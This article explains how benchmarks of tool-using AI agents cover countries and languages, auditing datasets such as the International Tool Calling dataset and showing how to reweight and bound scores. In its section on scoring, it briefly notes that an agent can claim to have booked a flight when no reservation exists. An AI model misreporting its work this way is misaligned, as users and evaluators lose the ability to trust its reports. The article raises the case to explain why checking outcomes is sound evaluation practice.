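# Country and language coverage in benchmarks of tool-using AI agents

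## How tool-using agents are tested, and where country and language enter

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that lets the model read or change something outside itself, for example by fetching a forecast, searching a shop's catalogue or cancelling a booking. Tools often work through a web interface (API) that a company offers to other programs. Developers and buyers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most of the tools, documentation and tasks in these benchmarks come from the United States, China and a few other countries, and most of the text is in English. A company in Jakarta or a ministry in Nairobi therefore has to work out how far a benchmark score applies to its own users, which depends on which parts of the test are tied to a particular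 country or language.

Tests of tool-using agents have usually had task text only in English. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compares its multilingual dataset with 20 earlier ones, all of which have English task text. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) lists two multilingual tests from 2025 that this comparison omits. MASSIVE-Agents has requests in 52 languages, and Ticket-Bench, a ticket-service test, covers six.

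### What the model sees of a tool

The model receives only a short text about each tool, not the program behind it. The most common standard for supplying this text is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its *Specification* (2025) describes it as an open protocol that links language-model applications to outside data and tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. On request, it returns a list of them, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. Here, "tool description" means the description and the schema together. The model uses this text to choose a tool and fill in its inputs. An argument value is the value given for an input, such as a city name or a date.

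Even a short tool description can contain assumptions about country. The sample tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a weather function whose only input is a location, described as "City name or zip code". The sample call passes "New York" and the sample result is 72°F. "Zip code" is an American term that developers may carry into their own tools when they copy the example. The same document recommends that tool names use only unaccented Latin letters, digits and three punctuation marks, so a Chinese or Thai tool normally has a Latin-letter name even when the rest of its description is in Chinese or Thai.

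### One task, from request to score

Zhang and Zhu mention a Japanese tourist planning a trip to Lijiang, a city in south-western China, who needs local weather from a Chinese service. The question and answer are both in Japanese. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a real tool that fits this case. The tool, *maps_weather*, looks up the weather for any Chinese city through AMap, a Chinese mapping service. Its description is in Chinese, and its one input is a city name or an official Chinese area code. Suppose a benchmark author builds a test task from the tourist example and this tool.

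The software that runs the test, usually called the harness, first gives the model system instructions (standing rules on how to work and format the output), the list of tool descriptions, and the tourist's request. The model has to match a Japanese question to a Chinese description and pick `maps_weather`, perhaps from dozens of tools. Then it has to fill in the city. The tourist writes Lijiang as 麗江, but in mainland China it is written 丽江. The description doesn't specify whether the service accepts the Japanese form. A careful agent would convert the name or look up the area code.

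The harness passes the call to the server, the server queries AMap, and the forecast comes back in Chinese. If the value was unusable, an error message comes back instead. Model Context Protocol recommends passing such messages to the model so it can correct itself and try again, which only helps if the model can understand the message. The protocol's sample error, about a departure date in the past, gives the current date as 08/08/2025. That date reads the same in American and European order, but most dates in the first twelve days of a month would be ambiguous. Once the model has the forecast, it writes an answer in Japanese.

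The last step is scoring. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of one attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, so the test's author can check the database. Answering a weather question changes no database, and the right answer is different tomorrow, so the author has to grade the tool call, the answer, or both. Zhang and Zhu grade the call by comparing the tool and each input's name and value with a reference. If the reference value is 丽江 and the match must be exact, an agent that passes a valid area code scores zero on that value, even though the tourist gets a correct forecast. Anthropic lists rejecting valid variants like this among the weaknesses of graders written in code. The alternative is a model judge, a language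 model that decides whether the answer is good enough, but it has to judge Japanese as well as it judges English.

Many tests also run over several turns. The tourist might first ask about "this weekend" and give the dates only when the agent asks for them. Because thousands of runs are too many for real tourists, a second language model plays the part. This simulated user has its own instructions, written in a particular language, and it can play the part badly. Nguyen and colleagues used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba as the customer in all their languages. They point out that when only the language of the conversation changes from English to Thai or Vietnamese, the simulated customer as well as the agent can cause a change in the score.

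### The parts of a test that carry language

In *BABELARENA*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated four existing agent benchmarks into a common set of 23 languages. Before translating, they had a coding agent run each benchmark and list all the text used in the run. The list covered task texts, policies, system instructions, the simulated user's instructions, tool documentation, databases, tool results, the code that parses the agent's output, scoring rubrics, judge instructions and constants inside the grading code. A slightly shorter version of the list, applied to the Lijiang task, looks like this.

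| Part of the test | In the Lijiang task | Language or country that it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A question in Japanese about tomorrow's weather | Japanese; the place is in China |
| System instructions | Rules for choosing tools and formatting output | Often English, whatever the request |
| Tool description | What `maps_weather` does and which input it takes | Chinese, apart from the Latin-letter name |
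| Argument value | 丽江, or an area code | Mainland spelling, or a Chinese official code |
| Database or website | AMap's weather data | Chinese cities only |
| Results and errors | The forecast, or a message that the city is unknown | The service's language, units and date format |
| Simulated user | A model playing the tourist | Japanese, and a guess at how Japanese travellers talk |
| Output parser | Code that finds the answer in the agent's output | The labels and formats that its author expected |
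| Judge | A reference call, or a model with a rubric | The language of the rubric and of the reference |

The rows for system instructions and the parser are easy to overlook. In the sample tasks that Zhang and Zhu print, the system instructions are in English and tell the model to respond in the language of the problem, so even a request in Hindi would reach the model with a page of English around it. The parser can require English even in a translated benchmark. One of the benchmarks that Kuang and colleagues translated is DeepPlanning, where the agent has to produce a travel plan. The scoring code looks for English labels such as "Day 1:" and "Accommodation:", so those labels stay in English in the Tamil and Khmer versions, and only the text after them changes.

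This table has no single right setting. The Lijiang task mixes Japanese, Chinese and probably English because the tourist's actual situation does, and putting every row in Japanese would make the task more consistent but less realistic. But a paper that reports a "Japanese" score without saying which rows were in Japanese leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it.

### Four things that "coverage" can mean

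When benchmark authors write that a test covers many countries or languages, they may have any of four facts in mind.

One is the provider country, the country of the organisation that supplies the tool. For the Lijiang task that is China, where AMap is based. Another is the country that the task is about, which here is also China. The two are often the same, but weather tools show how they can differ. Conare's *MCP Weather Server MCP Server*, a marketplace listing, describes a server that runs on the US National Weather Service and, according to its error text, supports only US locations. Its two tools have the same names as those in Model Context Protocol's beginner's tutorial. The provider country is the US, and the server can only support tasks about the US. Even if a benchmark author translated the server's text into Japanese, the tourist would still get no forecast for Lijiang. Google's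 weather tool also has an American provider, but Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives examples in Los Angeles, Paris and London, and the tool's description includes an instruction to add the region or country to any city name. It is a global tool, one that serves users in many places, whereas the AMap and National Weather Service tools are region-specific.

Each part of the test also has its own language, as listed in the right-hand column above. Where the agent's users live is a separate matter, and it can't be inferred from the language of the request. The tourist lives in Japan, thinks of prices in yen, and may have no Chinese phone number to register with for a local service. Kuang and colleagues have one Spanish version and one Arabic version of each task, so their Spanish result cannot distinguish a user in Madrid from one in Lima.

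A test can be very broad in one of these senses and narrow in the others. MASSIVE-Agents has requests in 52 languages, but Nguyen and colleagues report that its function names stay in English and each task is a single turn. MAPS, a benchmark of agent performance and security, covers 12 languages but translates only the instructions. Kuang and colleagues compare seven multilingual agent benchmarks, including their own. They find that all seven put the task text into other languages, but only SEATauBench and BabelArena also do this for the tool descriptions. The language of the tool descriptions may not matter much to a user whose local services document their tools in English anyway, but it is half the problem for the Lijiang tourist.

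BabelArena covers the most languages of the seven and translates all the parts that the comparison tracks. Its 16,077 task instances are 699 tasks, each in 23 languages. One of its sources, VitaBench, has tasks on food delivery, restaurants and travel that were originally written in Chinese, so even the English version is a translation. The Tamil version tests how an agent handles those tasks in Tamil, but none of them started from a delivery service in Chennai. BabelArena does not claim that they did, and it deliberately keeps the tasks the same so that results can be compared between languages.

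The International Tool Calling dataset of Zhang and Zhu, by contrast, has tools from 40 countries and tasks in 29 languages. A model wrote each single-tool request in the language of the tool's country, or in English if the tool was global, so a Chinese weather tool gets a Chinese question. The paper gives the example of a Japanese tourist in Lijiang as a reason for building the dataset, but this rule does not produce such a case. Country and language therefore mostly vary together, so a low score on Japanese tasks could come from the language, the tools, or both.

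### Three ways of counting success

Agents do not behave the same way each time. A model that passes 丽江 on one run may pass "Lijiang" on the next, so benchmark authors run each task several times, most often three, and there are three common ways to turn the results into a number. Take four invented tasks from the same trip:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a train to Lijiang | solved | solved | solved |
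| Check the weather in Lijiang | solved | failed | solved |
| Book a guesthouse | failed | failed | solved |
| Refund a museum ticket | failed | failed | failed |

Pass@1 is the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Here the agent succeeded in 6 of 12 attempts, so pass@1 is 50%. Pass@3 is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, which is three out of four here, or 75%. Pass^3 is the share solved in all three attempts. The agent did this only for the train task, so pass^3 is 25%. With one attempt per task the measures are identical, so Kuang and colleagues can write pass@1 as Pass^1.

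Pass@3 helps show whether a task is possible. If no agent solves the Thai version of a task that most agents solve in English, evaluators should check the translation before attributing the failures to the agents. Pass@1 is closer to what the tourist experiences, while pass^3 is relevant to a company that will get the same question from thousands of tourists.

For a single task with a known success rate, pass^3 is the cube of pass@1. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row in about 42% of cases (0.75³). Cubing the average pass@1 across a benchmark gives too low a figure whenever some tasks are easier than others, because the agent succeeds at the easy ones every time. In the table above, it would give 12.5% (0.5³), half the true value.

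The size of the estimate's error depends on the agent. On the text part of τ³-Bench, a customer-service test with a simulated user, Kuang and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 69.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and 62.6% for Anthropic's Claude-Opus-4.8. Cubing those figures gives pass^3 estimates of 33% and 25%. The measured pass^3 was 38.5% for GPT-5.6-Terra and 49.5% for Claude, which reverses their order. Claude repeatedly failed the same tasks, while GPT-5.6-Terra's failures were spread over tasks that it could also solve. The measured figures are averages over 23 languages, so they don't show which agent would serve the tourist better in Japanese.

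## Find out which countries and languages the tools come from

A benchmark that covers 40 countries can have a thousand tools from one and three from another. The number of countries in an abstract doesn't show this, but the released files usually do. Going through the tool list takes some manual work but no model runs, so it makes sense to do it before interpreting a score.

### How to audit a tool list

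The first step is to list every tool in a spreadsheet, one row per tool, and delete repeats. Benchmark files often attach the same tool to many tasks, so without this step an American weather tool that appears in 200 tasks would count as 200 American tools. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 68.8% of tool records in the tool-use benchmark BFCL v4 exactly repeated an earlier name and description, as did 85.6% in the English part of UltraTool, another tool-use benchmark. Among 2,766 tools from running MCP servers, the figure was 0.4%.

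Many of the remaining tools may not work. Afsar took a random sample of 400 servers from those in the official MCP registry that users install through the package service npm and run on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each one once, without credentials. Only 195 responded, 150 never started, 53 required credentials, and two packages had disappeared. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar share of entries in six MCP marketplaces were usable, 49.1% of 17,630. It also found that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one marketplace, so an auditor who merges marketplaces has to remove duplicates again. The auditor can keep tools that don't work in the spreadsheet and mark them. If none of a country's tools work, a benchmark that needs live calls doesn't cover that country.

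The spreadsheet then needs four kinds of information.

The **provider country** can be hard to determine because the person who writes an MCP server often has no connection to the service behind it. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 18 tools on different servers that all send email through Google's Gmail, though companies and individual developers maintain them. The internet-scanning company Censys found a server that appears to be an outsider's connection to Snoonu, a food delivery app in Qatar. The server's author could live anywhere. It is best to record the server's author and the service's owner in separate columns and to take the provider country from the owner, whose data and terms determine what the tool can do.

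A server's location is a poor guide to which country a tool comes from. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) covers 179 remote servers from two public registries, and 85.5% of those that could be reached were on the network of Cloudflare, an American company. A tool that a Kenyan company hosts on that network would look American if it were classified by server location.

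A tool's description and sample values usually show which country it serves, but a test call with a local place, currency or phone number is a better check. Claims of "global" coverage also need checking, since a currency converter described that way may still lack the Kenyan shilling.

**Documentation language.** Language-detection software can sort the descriptions, but tool names should be left out of its input because they are normally in Latin letters, whatever language the description is in. Documentation language also has to be recorded separately from function. For example, Censys found two servers with nearly the same tools for controlling a Windows computer, but only one had its descriptions in Chinese.

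The task language count is the number of tasks in each language, with a separate count for the test set if the benchmark also has training data. A table of task language against the country each tool serves is more useful than either count alone, because it shows whether any question in Japanese uses a tool from outside Japan.

The auditor should also write down where the benchmark's developers looked for tools and what they filtered out. *MCPVerse* (2025), for example, has 65 MCP servers from the marketplaces Smithery, mcp.so and ModelScope. Its selection rules favour services that come from established organisations or have many users, and limit the number that need an API key (an access code issued to registered users). Both rules make the benchmark easier to reproduce, but they would also tend to exclude a bank or map service that has a modest national user base and gives keys only to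 local customers.

### The International Tool Calling dataset, audited

The International Tool Calling dataset of Zhang and Zhu is a good case to practise on, because they set out to fix the lack of geographic variety in earlier datasets and published most of the numbers that an audit needs. They collected 49,937 interfaces from five sources:

| Source | Kind | Interfaces | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
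| RapidAPI | International marketplace | 25,123 | 50.3% |
| Juhe Data | Chinese marketplace | 11,984 | 24.0% |
| Public APIs | General list on GitHub | 6,412 | 12.8% |
| XiaRou | Chinese marketplace | 3,541 | 7.1% |
| Free API | Chinese list on GitHub | 2,877 | 5.8% |

The three Chinese sources together supplied 36.9% of this pool. No source specialises in India, Indonesia, Brazil or any African country, so tools from those places could enter only through RapidAPI or the GitHub lists.

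Zhang and Zhu then ran test scripts every week while they built the dataset. They removed interfaces that didn't respond, returned errors or empty results, or answered in the wrong format. They also wanted interfaces that anyone could call without a key. This left 3,571 interfaces, about 7% of the original pool. The source shares above describe the pool before this cut, which could have changed them a lot. For instance, a service that accepts connections only from its own country would fail every weekly check if the scripts ran abroad, even if it worked reliably for local users.

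Of the remaining tools, 2,291 (64.2%) are global. Zhang and Zhu write that these come "primarily" from American providers but don't give a number. If "primarily" means more than half, at least 1,146 of the global tools are American. That is about a third of the whole dataset, not counting any region-specific American tools.

That leaves 1,280 region-specific tools. China and the United States account for 61.79% of them, or about 791. The other 38 countries share the remaining 489, an average of about 13 each. Zhang and Zhu say Africa and parts of Asia are underrepresented.

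The mix of subjects also limits coverage. Finance makes up 14.25% of the tools and general data services 12.9%, while travel makes up 0.22%, or about eight tools. The dataset therefore has very little for tourists from any country, although its paper uses a Japanese tourist in Lijiang as its example.

The tasks are more concentrated than the tools. English has 12,187 tasks, which Zhang and Zhu give as 69.48% of 17,540, and Chinese has 3,504. Together they make up about 89%. Zhang and Zhu's counts for each language add up to 17,651, but the difference changes these shares by no more than about half a point. Hindi comes third with 513 tasks. Only eight of the 29 languages have more than 100. Swahili has 29, Italian nine and Zulu two.

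Latin has 16 tasks, nearly twice as many as Italian. Probably no country in the dataset documents its APIs in Latin, so some of these labels may be language-detection errors. An auditor can find out in a few minutes by reading the 16 tasks, and should also check the Italian, Galician and Xhosa labels, which have similarly small counts.

The test set has 1,750 tasks, only about a tenth of the total. If each language makes up the same share of the test set as of all the tasks, the test set has about 12 tasks in Japanese and three in Swahili, far too few to score either language separately.

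### How much of the English comes from the construction

Zhang and Zhu attribute the dominance of English to the large number of global tools from the United States and to the use of English as a common language for API documentation. Both explanations are plausible, but another cause is their own rule that the model writes single-tool questions in English if the tool is global.

This rule has a large effect because 14,295 of the 17,540 tasks use a single tool. If every tool had produced the same number of tasks, the rule alone would have made about 64% of single-tool tasks English. Across all tasks, the actual share is 69.48%, and region-specific tools from the United States and other English-speaking countries could account for much of what the rule doesn't explain. The dataset's English share therefore mostly reflects how Zhang and Zhu labelled the tools and told the model to use the labels.

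Global translation and currency tools have users in Thailand and Kenya, so the model could have written questions in Thai and Swahili for the same tools. The dataset would then have been less English, but its providers would still have been the same American ones. That would have made it better for testing how an agent handles Thai, but not for testing whether it can use Thai services.

When choosing tools for the questions, Zhang and Zhu deliberately included ones from countries with few interfaces, so the task counts may understate how concentrated the supply was. The effect of the quality filter is harder to guess. Two models, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro, scored 44,198 generated questions on five criteria, including whether the language suited its users. Both had to give more than four out of five, which removed 25,830 questions. A hundred human annotators, screened with language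 proficiency tests and monitored with hidden control questions, then checked the rest and removed another 828. They could catch bad questions that both models had passed, but couldn't restore any good questions in Xhosa or Kannada that a model had marked down because it reads those languages poorly. Anyone building a similar dataset should publish the number of rejected questions per language, so that readers can see whether this happened.

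### What its model results can and can't show

Zhang and Zhu tested 24 models on the 1,750 test tasks. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 89.0% for choosing tools and 81.6% for filling in their inputs. (F1 combines the share of the model's choices that were right with the share of the right choices that it made.) DeepSeek-V3 was the best open model at filling in inputs, with 75.5%. The makers of all these models have since replaced them. The ranking was also not quite fair at the time. GPT-4o had written the questions, and GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Claude-3.5-Sonnet had each written one candidate answer to every question. Human experts then chose the reference answers from only these candidates.

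One measure, "language matching", is the share of cases in which the model reasons in the language of the question. GPT-4o scored 97.95%, and the weakest models scored about 75%. If the test set has the same share of English questions as the full dataset, a model that always reasoned in English would score about 69%, so the lower scores are less impressive than they look.

Zhang and Zhu trained several small Qwen2.5 models on the whole multilingual training set and, separately, on only its English part, then tested both versions on the non-English test tasks. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an F1 score of about 54% for filling in tool inputs. English-only training raised this to 79.6%, and training on all languages raised it to 88.8%.

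Zhang and Zhu conclude that English-only training significantly limits performance in other languages. The 9-point difference is real, but the all-language training set was also larger. If English has the same share of the 15,790 training tasks as of the full dataset, the English set had about 11,000 tasks, making the all-language set about 44% larger. A fair comparison would have used 11,000 tasks chosen at random from all languages, but they don't report one.

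Even that control would not separate the effect of language from the effect of tools. Because of the rule about global tools, the non-English tasks mostly involve region-specific tools, so the all-language version had also seen more tools like those in the test. It may have learned how Chinese services name their inputs rather than how to handle questions in Chinese. Chinese also accounts for 64% of the non-English tasks in the dataset, so there is little reason to expect the same 9 points in Thai or Swahili. English-only training delivered about three-quarters of the total gain, and the source of the remaining quarter is unclear.

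### Where people download tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. About half of the downloads with a known location came from addresses in the United States. This figure describes where people install tools, and Stein notes that the geography of the tools themselves is not available, so it is not evidence that half of all tools are American.

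Stein's examples show how far the two can differ. Most downloads of a server that creates Word documents come from Asia, although Word is an American product. A server for trading on the MetaTrader platform gets most of its downloads from Cyprus.

The location data also cover a small part of the collection. They come from PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, which records the internet address behind each download. Stein had no such data for npm, the equivalent store for JavaScript. Of 11,174 servers with tools that change something outside the agent, 2,467 had any download figures and 528 had figures by country, for the twelve months to October 2025. Stein warns that PyPI has mainly Western users and that the counts leave out private mirrors, copies of the store that organisations run for themselves. An address can also point to the wrong country, as when a developer in Jakarta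 sets up an agent on a rented machine in Virginia and the download counts as American.

Stein's figures are inconsistent. The US share is about 50% in the results, 49.7% in a table that compares several studies, and 57% in the conclusion. China's share is 5% in the results and the conclusion but 11.0% in the table. The table may differ partly because it covers all types of tool, while the results cover only tools that take actions. That doesn't explain the 57%, or why the same 528 servers have 11.91 million downloads in the description of the method and 6.73 million in the caption of the map. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a shorter account of the study, gives about half for the US, 20% for Western Europe and 5% for China. For the US, "about half of PyPI downloads" is safe to quote. For China, quoting the range of 5% to 11% is more honest than quoting either number.

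### No count by provider country yet

No study from 2026 appears to have counted MCP servers by provider country or documentation language, though several are similar enough to be mistaken for such a count on a quick read.

Tang and colleagues have the broadest collection, with 17 marketplaces, including six run by Chinese organisations. Guo and colleagues covered six marketplaces, none of them Chinese-run. In Tang and colleagues' collection, the Chinese directories hold about 206,000 of the 368,754 valid listings (56%), and four American ones hold about 82,000 (22%). But a Chinese directory can list an American tool, and many tools appear in several directories. The largest Chinese directory, mcpmarket.cn, has 134,905 valid listings, more than the 124,267 different servers that Tang and colleagues found across all 17 directories after removing duplicates. Its size is therefore a poor measure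 of how many tools Chinese organisations provide.

Tang and colleagues also missed relevant tools that companies offer only as hosted services, because they looked only at servers with source code available on GitHub. The "seven languages" in which they extracted tools are programming languages such as Python and Go.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* lists services by country, based on a scan in April 2026. Of the 7,697 services that the scan could reach by IP address alone, 3,057 were in the US, 950 in China and 720 in Germany. The table leaves out another 4,823 services that need a hostname. It shows where the machines are, not necessarily where the tools were made. Finland has almost as many services as Japan (209 against 217), which probably reflects cheap data centres more than a Finnish lead in making tools.

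The three studies give very different impressions of China:

| Study | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | PyPI downloads, by the downloader's address | 50–57% | 5–11% |
| Censys | Exposed MCP services, by the machine's location | 39.7% | 12.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | Marketplace listings, by the marketplace operator's country | 22% | 56% |

None of these numbers can stand in for provider country, and averaging them would make no sense.

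The nearest evidence on documentation language comes from agent skills, written instructions that an agent can load to learn how to do a task. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *M-SQE*, went through about 84,700 entries in more than a dozen public skill collections. They estimate that about 79,700 were in English (94%), 4,000 in Chinese, 700 in French, 200 in Korean and 80 in Japanese. They found none in Hindi or Swahili. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) uses a different collection, 133,149 skills from the marketplace skills.sh, and software classified 9,830 of them (7.4%) as not English. Because the two studies agree, an English share above 90% is credible for public skills. The share for MCP tool descriptions could well be similar, but it need not match, because anyone can write a skill, which is a page of prose, while a tool needs a working service.

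*From Anatomy to Smells* also shows how other languages disappear from research. Its first filtering step removed the 9,830 non-English skills. That is reasonable in a study of how people write English skills, but the marketplace will look entirely English to anyone who reuses the cleaned data.

An auditor could make a rough count in a few days by drawing 400 servers at random from the whole official MCP registry, then looking up each server's provider and reading its description by hand. The registry had 24,135 servers in August 2026, according to Afsar, whose published scripts draw a reproducible random sample. For a share near 50%, the estimate would have a margin of about five percentage points either way. That is enough to settle whether American providers are a majority, but not to measure the shares of small countries. If none of the 400 servers had a Kenyan provider, Kenya could still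 have up to about 0.75% of the registry, or 180 servers. The sample would also cover only this registry, so the Chinese directories would need their own samples.

### Why the United States and English dominate

Zhang and Zhu give smaller local markets and less publicly available infrastructure as two reasons why other countries contribute so few region-specific tools. A company needs customers among outside developers to justify documenting and maintaining a public interface, and a large home market supplies them. American companies' products also already have users everywhere, so other people build tools for those products, such as the 18 ways to send a message through Gmail.

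The subject matter probably contributes too. Stein puts 67% of MCP tools in software development and other IT work. Tang and colleagues put only 15% in software development, but they count infrastructure, data, security and AI separately, so the two results conflict less than they seem. IT tools depend little on country, and their users are programmers used to English documentation. Tools for filing taxes or booking clinic appointments have to be local, and there are fewer of them.

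These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has tested them against the possibility that the collectors looked in the wrong places. Stein searched GitHub for the English phrase "mcp server", required at least one star from another user, and added the American marketplace Smithery. A project with documentation only in Chinese or Korean could lack the phrase, and one hosted only on a domestic code-sharing site would not be on GitHub. In the International Tool Calling dataset, China is the only country outside the English-speaking world with a large presence, and the only such country whose own marketplaces Zhang and Zhu searched.

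The average of 13 tools for each of the 38 other countries may reflect a real shortage, or it may only reflect what RapidAPI and a few GitHub lists include. Searching each country's own sources in its own language would show which. These sources include government data portals, the developer pages of payment, transport and delivery companies, and the directories local programmers use. If the search finds only 15 working tools for Kenya, the shortage there is real and a Kenyan benchmark will need simulated services, but if it finds 300, the benchmark can use those.

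## Work out what an average score says about one country or language

The task counts from an audit are also the weights in the benchmark's average. If the overall score is the share of tasks that an agent solves, then

overall score = Σ (share of tasks in a language × score in that language),

where the sum runs over all the languages. The same formula works for countries, or for any other groups of tasks that don't overlap.

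A language with few tasks has little effect on the average score. Swahili has 29 of the 17,540 tasks in the International Tool Calling dataset, or 0.17%. If an agent went from solving all of them to solving none, its average would fall by less than 0.2 points. A one-point drop in its English score would lower the average about four times as much, because English has 69.48% of the tasks.

### Three averages from the same results

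The main score is usually a task-weighted average. Every task counts equally, so each language counts in proportion to its number of tasks. The average measures the agent's performance on that set of tasks.

The equal-weight average is the mean of the language scores. With 29 languages, English makes up 3.4% of the result, compared with 69.48% in the average over all tasks. This keeps English from dominating the result, but it gives two Zulu tasks as much influence as 12,187 English ones. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task in the dataset, the ten tasks in Croatian, Galician, Kannada and Zulu combined would cause about 60% of the random variation in the equal-weight average. BabelArena avoids this problem by having the same 699 tasks in each of its 23 languages, so the two averages are identical.

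For someone choosing an agent, the most useful number is usually a reweighted average. It weights the benchmark's score in each language by that language's share of the requests the agent will get, instead of its share of the benchmark's tasks.

In a hypothetical example, Model A scores 85% in English and 45% in every other language. Model B scores 78% in English and 58% in each of the others.

| Weighting | English share | Model A | Model B |
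|---|---|---|---|
| Task shares of the International Tool Calling dataset | 69.48% | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| Break-even point | 65% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| A service with 30% English requests | 30% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Equal weight for 29 languages | 3.4% | 46.4% | 58.7% |

Model A leads on the benchmark, but a service with mostly non-English requests should prefer model B. A is 7 points better in English and B is 13 points better in other languages, so they tie when 7 times the English share equals 13 times the rest, which happens when English makes up 13/20, or 65%, of requests. A buyer who has language scores for two models can do this sum quickly, and often doesn't need precise figures for how many requests are in each language. Here, the buyer only needs to know that English makes up well under 65%.

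A's benchmark lead of 0.9 points in the first row is also too small to show that A is better. On a test set of 1,750 tasks with the dataset's language shares, the 95% margin on the difference between the two models would be about 2.8 points either way. At 30% English, B leads by 7 points with a margin of about 4.3. The margin grows because reweighting puts 70% of the weight on the non-English tasks, which are only about 534 of the 1,750. Both margins treat the two models' results as independent, but both models attempt the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would usually give narrower margins.

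### Choosing the weights

The weights should be shares of requests rather than shares of users, since some users send far more requests than others. A company that already runs an agent or a help desk can count requests in its logs. The logs can understate demand in a language the current service handles badly, because people switch to English or stop asking. A survey of customers, or of the people who gave up, would help correct this. If some failures do much more harm than others, the company can also weight by harm, so that a lost payment counts for more than a wrong opening time.

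The score also has to cover the right group of languages. Chinese makes up nearly two-thirds of the non-English tasks in the International Tool Calling dataset, so the dataset's "non-English" score mostly reflects performance in Chinese and shouldn't be used as a score for Swahili.

Even a score for a single language can average over quite different varieties. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Arabic-centred models, describes Arabic as a group of varieties. People write and speak formally in Modern Standard Arabic, but use Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine, Maghrebi and other dialects every day, and increasingly write them in Latin letters. To calculate an average that fits its own use, a company in Cairo needs a score and a weight for each of these forms of Arabic. A test entirely in Modern Standard Arabic supplies only one of the scores.

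### Running the formula backwards

When a paper gives the overall score and the score for one part of the test, a reader can calculate the score for the rest. Zhang and Zhu published no scores by language for their 24 models, but a reader can work out separate scores for English and non-English tasks from their training experiment on the small Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model.

Before training, the model had an F1 score of 53.8% for filling in tool inputs on the whole test set and 54.2% on its non-English part. If English makes up 69.48% of the test set, as it does of the dataset, the English score must have been about 53.6%, since 0.6948 × 53.6 + 0.3052 × 54.2 is about 53.8, so there was almost no gap. After training on all languages, the model scored 90.2% overall and 88.8% outside English, which implies about 90.8% in English and a gap of two points. For choosing the right tool, the untrained model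 did better outside English, with 72.8% against an implied 64.8%. These English figures are approximate because F1 isn't an exact average over tasks.

That result is surprising for a dataset meant to expose weaknesses outside English. One possible explanation is that the non-English part is mostly Chinese, which a model from Alibaba should handle well. The tools in that part may also be easier to tell apart. The calculation doesn't measure performance in Swahili, but it shows that a reader should not assume a large language gap just because English dominates the task list.

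### When reweighting cannot help

The International Tool Calling dataset has no tasks in Bengali. A company in Dhaka that expects 80% of its requests in Bengali and 20% in English can therefore calculate only a range for its overall success rate. If model A scores 85% in English, that rate could be anywhere from 17%, if the model fails every Bengali request, to 97%, if it solves them all. If only 5% of requests were in Bengali, the range would be five points wide, which the company could probably accept. The share of requests in untested languages is thus a simple measure of the uncertainty in the overall success rate.

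Some evaluators would use the Hindi score in place of the missing Bengali one. This may be a reasonable guess, since the languages are related, but they have different scripts, and payment services in Bangladesh differ from those in India. Evaluators who do this should report the result with and without the substitution.

Unrepresentative tasks are harder to notice because the language still gets a score. Suppose all the Swahili tasks in a test are about weather and exchange rates, but a Nairobi bank's customers want to reverse a mobile payment. If the bank raises Swahili's weight from 0.17% to 70%, the overall score will depend mainly on weather and exchange rates. It will remain irrelevant to the bank unless new tasks cover what its customers want to do.

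### How many tasks a language needs

The International Tool Calling test set is expected to contain about three Swahili tasks. An agent that solves two of them scores 67%, but three tasks are too few to predict reliably how it would do on the next hundred.

The usual formula for a 95% margin, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down here. With p = 2/3 and n = 3 it gives a range of 13% to 120%. The Wilson interval is a standard alternative that works for small samples and never goes outside 0 to 100%. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

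[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For two successes out of three, this gives a range of about 21% to 94%. An agent that fails four times in five and one that almost never fails could both produce this result. Even three out of three is compatible with an underlying success rate as low as 44%.

The next table applies the formula to five of the dataset's languages, assuming that the test set keeps the dataset's language shares and that the agent scores two-thirds in each.

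| Language | Tasks in the dataset | Expected in the test set | 95% interval for a score of 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12,187 | 1,216 | 64–69% |
| Chinese | 3,504 | 350 | 62–71% |
| Hindi | 513 | 51 | 53–78% |
| Japanese | 119 | 12 | 39–86% |
| Swahili | 29 | 3 | 21–94% |

The true position is probably worse than this, for two reasons.

Zhang and Zhu split the data by tool rather than by language, so that the test would include tools the models had not seen in training. The dataset averages about five tasks per tool. If the 29 Swahili tasks come from six tools, and each tool had a one-in-ten chance of going into the test set, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that the test set has no Swahili tasks, but it could also have five or ten.

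The other reason is that tasks for the same tool tend to succeed or fail together. If an agent misreads the description of an Indian train service, it will probably get all five of that tool's tasks wrong. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks per tool and r is the correlation between their results. With five tasks per tool and a correlation of 0.3, Hindi's 51 tasks carry about as much information as 23 independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration because nobody has published this correlation for the dataset, but an evaluator could calculate it from the raw results.

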